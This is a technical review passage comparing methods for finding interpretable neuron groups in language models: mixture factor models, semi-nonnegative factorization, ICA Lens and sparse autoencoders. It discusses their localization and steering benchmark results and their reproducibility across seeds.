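Themes often span several regions. A language model judged that 61 percent of 670 regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest regions, and 20 percent with all three. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for randomly paired regions, but they suggest that an analyst would have to combine several regions to get a pathway for emotions, for example.

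### Localization

In a localization test, researchers look for the part of the activations that holds a particular variable. They copy that part from one input to another and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. The RAVEL test uses facts about places (continent, country and language), and the MCQA test uses the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

A supervised procedure called desiderata-based masking (DBM) selects which components to copy from PCA, sparse autoencoders and the mixture. DBM can also select neurons directly. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead uses the labels to learn its own directions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

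| Model | Variable | PCA | Autoencoder | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
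| Llama-3.1-8B | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture outperformed the autoencoders on all eight tasks and DAS on both continent tasks. The comparison with autoencoders somewhat favours the mixture, because Shafran and colleagues fitted new, smaller mixtures to the benchmark's training inputs and reported the best of several settings. The autoencoder scores came from an earlier evaluation of large, general-purpose autoencoders.

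Shafran and colleagues also tested a single global factor model with as many factors as one region of the mixture. It did as well as the mixture on RAVEL but reached only about 35 percent on answer position in both models. They take this as evidence that harder tasks need local structure. However, PCA, which is also global and linear, reached 77.9 and 74.3 percent on the same task. The single factor model may have failed mainly because it had too few factors (at most 50).

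Another test restricted the Gemma mixture to region means. Accuracy on RAVEL hardly changed, but accuracy on answer position fell from 80 to 39 percent. Apparently, the region alone is enough to identify facts about a place, while the position of the answer depends on variation within regions. The drop is the clearest evidence that the local loadings contain useful information.

### Steering

In the steering test, Shafran and colleagues prompted each model with "I think that" and moved its activations partway towards a region's mean μᵣ, replacing x with (1 − α)x + αμᵣ for a range of α values. GPT-4o-mini rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it expressed the region's theme. The score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best α.

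The comparison used 250 regions or autoencoder features in each layer. The mixture's median score was about twice that of the autoencoders in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although one of the two Llama layers was an exception. Differences in means, a supervised baseline, also did worse than the mixture in most settings. Asking for the topic in the prompt and ReFT-r1, another supervised method, both worked better than any of the unsupervised methods. Adding more regions did not consistently improve the results.

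The scores were low in absolute terms. On a separate sample of 100 from one Gemma layer, the mixture averaged 0.24 out of 2 and the autoencoder averaged 0.195. The mixture's text was also less fluent, with ratings of 0.84 to 0.90 in Gemma compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the autoencoders.

The steering benchmark uses only the region means, so it does not test the factor loadings. Steering with k-means centroids instead would show whether the factor model contributes anything to the result.

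### Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization

A more direct way to find groups of neurons is to factor the activation matrix under constraints that make the groups easier to interpret. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, did this for the neurons inside the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, also called the MLP. In the notation used here, they write

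A ≈ SZᵀ.

S has one row per input and one column per pathway. Its entries are pathway activities, which can't be negative. Z has one row per neuron and one column per pathway. Its entries serve as loadings and can have either sign. The equation has no terms for the neurons' means or uniquenesses.

The algorithm starts from random values and repeats three steps.

1. Hold the activity S fixed and find Z by least squares.
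2. In each column of Z, keep the 1 percent of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Hold Z fixed and multiply each entry of S by a non-negative ratio. The ratio is above 1 if raising the entry would reduce the error and below 1 if lowering it would.

Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 such neurons per layer, so each pathway contains about 143 of them.

Requiring non-negative activity rules out some rotations but not all mixtures. Suppose two pathways have activities s₁ and s₂ and loadings z₁ and z₂. Replacing the activities with s₁ and s₁ + s₂, and the loadings with z₁ − z₂ and z₂, gives the same fit, because s₁(z₁ − z₂) + (s₁ + s₂)z₂ = s₁z₁ + s₂z₂. Both activities are still non-negative. But z₁ − z₂ usually has more nonzero entries than z₁, so the limit of 1 percent excludes this alternative. The choice of pathways therefore depends largely on the assumption that few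 neurons take part in each.

Because the outgoing weights of feed-forward neurons are known, an analyst can calculate how a group of these neurons acts on the rest of the network instead of inferring it from their shared activity. Multiplying a column of Z by the layer's output weights gives the pathway's direct contribution to the layer's output.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva extracted 100 to 400 pathways per layer from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. To test detection, they had GPT-4o-mini describe each pathway from the inputs that activated it most, then generated five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the pathways matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones, which is similar to the result for public sparse autoencoders. They measured the match as the cosine between the pathway's loadings and the activations, which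 is a loading-weighted sum of the activations apart from scale. When pathways share neurons, the score for one will also rise when a related pathway is active.

In steering, the pathways outperformed the autoencoders in every layer tested and often matched or outperformed differences in means. The average score in Llama rose from 0.10 out of 2 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23.

The most informative experiment concerned the days of the week in GPT-2 Large. The pathways for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core neurons raised the output scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the scores of the others in 40 of 42 cases. This is better evidence for groups of neurons than the masking of functional networks, because each group has a specific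 effect in the expected direction. However, the published results cover only day names, so they don't show how much amplifying the core neurons raised the scores of other words.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva call the method robust because three ways of choosing the starting values gave similar detection and steering scores. However, the scores could be similar even if the pathways were different. A later paper, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), makes this distinction for autoencoders in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

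All the benchmarks used fewer than 500 pathways, far fewer than the number of neurons. Nobody yet knows whether the method works with thousands.

### ICA Lens

Liu and Han keep a single global set of components but choose the rotation by looking for non-Gaussian activity. Their method, ICA Lens, adds three fixes to help FastICA converge.

- It divides each row of A by its length.
- It accepts a fit when 95 percent of the components have converged, and marks the others as unstable.
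- If a layer still fails, it halves the number of components and tries again, down to a minimum of 16.

The software stores scoring weights and loadings separately, as a "reading map" and a "writing map". Analysts use the reading map to find the inputs on which a component is active and the writing map to change the activations. This avoids the error of using loadings as scoring weights.

Liu and Han tested whether people could interpret the components of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each of 50 randomly chosen components per model, expert annotators looked at the inputs with the strongest scores, proposed a label, and wrote new sentences that should or should not activate the component. For a component labelled "after", the score was −22.7 on "The puppy ran after the ball" and 1.5 when "through" replaced "after".

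Of the 150 components, 127 received a label with high confidence and eight remained unclear. A second expert then wrote new sentences to test the 127 confident labels, and judged 121 of them supported and six partly supported. Testing labels on new sentences gives stronger evidence than relying only on top examples. But the second expert knew the original labels, and applying the same protocol to random directions would show how often annotators can find a label for an arbitrary direction.

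Many components responded to single words (54) or short phrases (33). Liu and Han also measured how much preceding text each component depends on by shortening the text and checking whether the component stayed among the strongest. Components with higher kurtosis depended on less context. This may explain why they are easier to label, since the cause is visible at the word itself, but it also means that selecting components by kurtosis favours local patterns.

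The fixes make ICA more likely to converge, but it might still find different components from another starting point or another sample of text. ICA also can't return more components than there are neurons, so it could not recover all three features in the example with two neurons.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are the most common tool for this kind of analysis. *BehaviorBox* (2025) gives their two equations, which in column form are

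f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder calculates the activity f of each feature, and the decoder reconstructs the activations from f. The function σ is often rectification, which sets negative values to zero. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping most features inactive on any one input.

An autoencoder's decoder resembles the factor model, with W_dec in place of the loadings and b_dec in place of the means. A loading refers to a factor of variance 1, so a decoder column is comparable to a loading only after it is multiplied by the standard deviation of the feature's activity. The encoder is a scoring rule, but the autoencoder learns it separately, whereas in factor analysis the scoring weights follow from the loadings and uniquenesses.

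Rectification allows more features than neurons. In the opening example, let the encoder weights and decoder columns both be the three feature directions, with no constants. On the input (1, 0), the encoder's weighted sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Rectification sets the negative sums to 0, and the decoder returns exactly (1, 0).

The table compares the four methods.

| | Mixture | Semi-nonnegative | ICA Lens | Autoencoder |
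|---|---|---|---|---|
| More features than neurons | Yes, across regions | Not tested | No | Yes |
| Separate covariances for each region | Yes | No | No | No |
| Uniquenesses | Yes | No | No | No |
| What determines the axes | Nothing within a region | Sparse loadings | Non-normal activity | Sparse activity |
| Scoring rule | Derived from loadings | Fitted with the loadings | Derived from loadings | Learned encoder |

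Only the mixture model separates shared from unshared variance, so with the other methods a single highly variable neuron can still look like a pathway. A mixture may also be able to put the very large activations at the first token in a separate region. All the studies described here fitted each layer separately, so they could not find the cross-layer pathways that Fiacco and colleagues were looking for. An untrained copy of the network would be a useful control for each method, since autoencoders find interpretable features in untrained networks too.

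Direct comparisons have given mixed results. Shafran and colleagues estimated that interpretable parts, weighted by length, made up 96 percent of the mixture's reconstructions and 29 percent of the autoencoders'. But for autoencoders, a language model judged whether a feature's published description fitted the text, while for local variation in the mixture, people judged whether an input resembled its neighbours. Liu and Han found that some published descriptions are wrong or too narrow, which would lower the autoencoders' score. For example, one feature described as "positive affirmations and encouragement" seemed to respond more to stories about women.

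In Shafran and colleagues' results, autoencoders had lower reconstruction error than the mixtures in only two of the four layers, although they also write that this was so in every setting. In layer 8 of Llama, the squared error was 0.023 for the autoencoder and 0.004 to 0.005 for the mixtures. In layer 18 of Gemma, the largest mixture had slightly lower error than the autoencoder (4.48 against 4.60).

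Liu and Han compared ICA with public autoencoders by removing the features most closely tied to a topic and checking whether this affected probes for that topic more than probes for other topics. ICA did better when a small or moderate number of features were removed, and autoencoders did as well or better when many were removed. The two methods found partly different directions, as most ICA components had only a moderate cosine similarity with the nearest autoencoder feature.

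### Different seeds and sizes

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their seed. For autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. They also found that features differed across seeds in several layers of three language models, with two data sets and several types of autoencoder.

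Even with the same number of active features, autoencoders that use rectification and a penalty on total activity were more consistent than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each input.

The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) moved features from a large autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace features that the small autoencoder already had, while others improved its reconstruction by adding information it had missed. But the larger autoencoder was no closer to a list of basic units, because many of its features were combinations of features from a smaller autoencoder. Leask and colleagues found this by training another autoencoder on the larger autoencoder's decoder columns.

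If a group of neurons appears with one seed but not another, it is hard to argue that the group is a pathway in the network itself. The alternatives have not been shown to be more consistent across seeds. The mixture and ICA Lens also start from random values, and different ways of initializing the mixture led to very different spacing between region means.

The case for autoencoders is that a decomposition can be useful without being the only correct one. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a practical way to divide up activation space, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task. Peng, Movva and colleagues make a related recommendation in the title of their 2025 paper, "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts", which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. If a feature leads a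 researcher to notice an unexpected pattern in the texts, they can check it on new texts, so it doesn't matter much whether training with another seed would have produced the same feature.

Chance can't explain the 30 percent of features that did recur, because among 131,000 unrelated directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, the best match for a given direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.07. An analyst who needs reproducible pathways could train several autoencoders and keep only the features that appear in all of them. The same filter would work for the other three methods, although recurring features can still come from the text rather than from anything the network learned.
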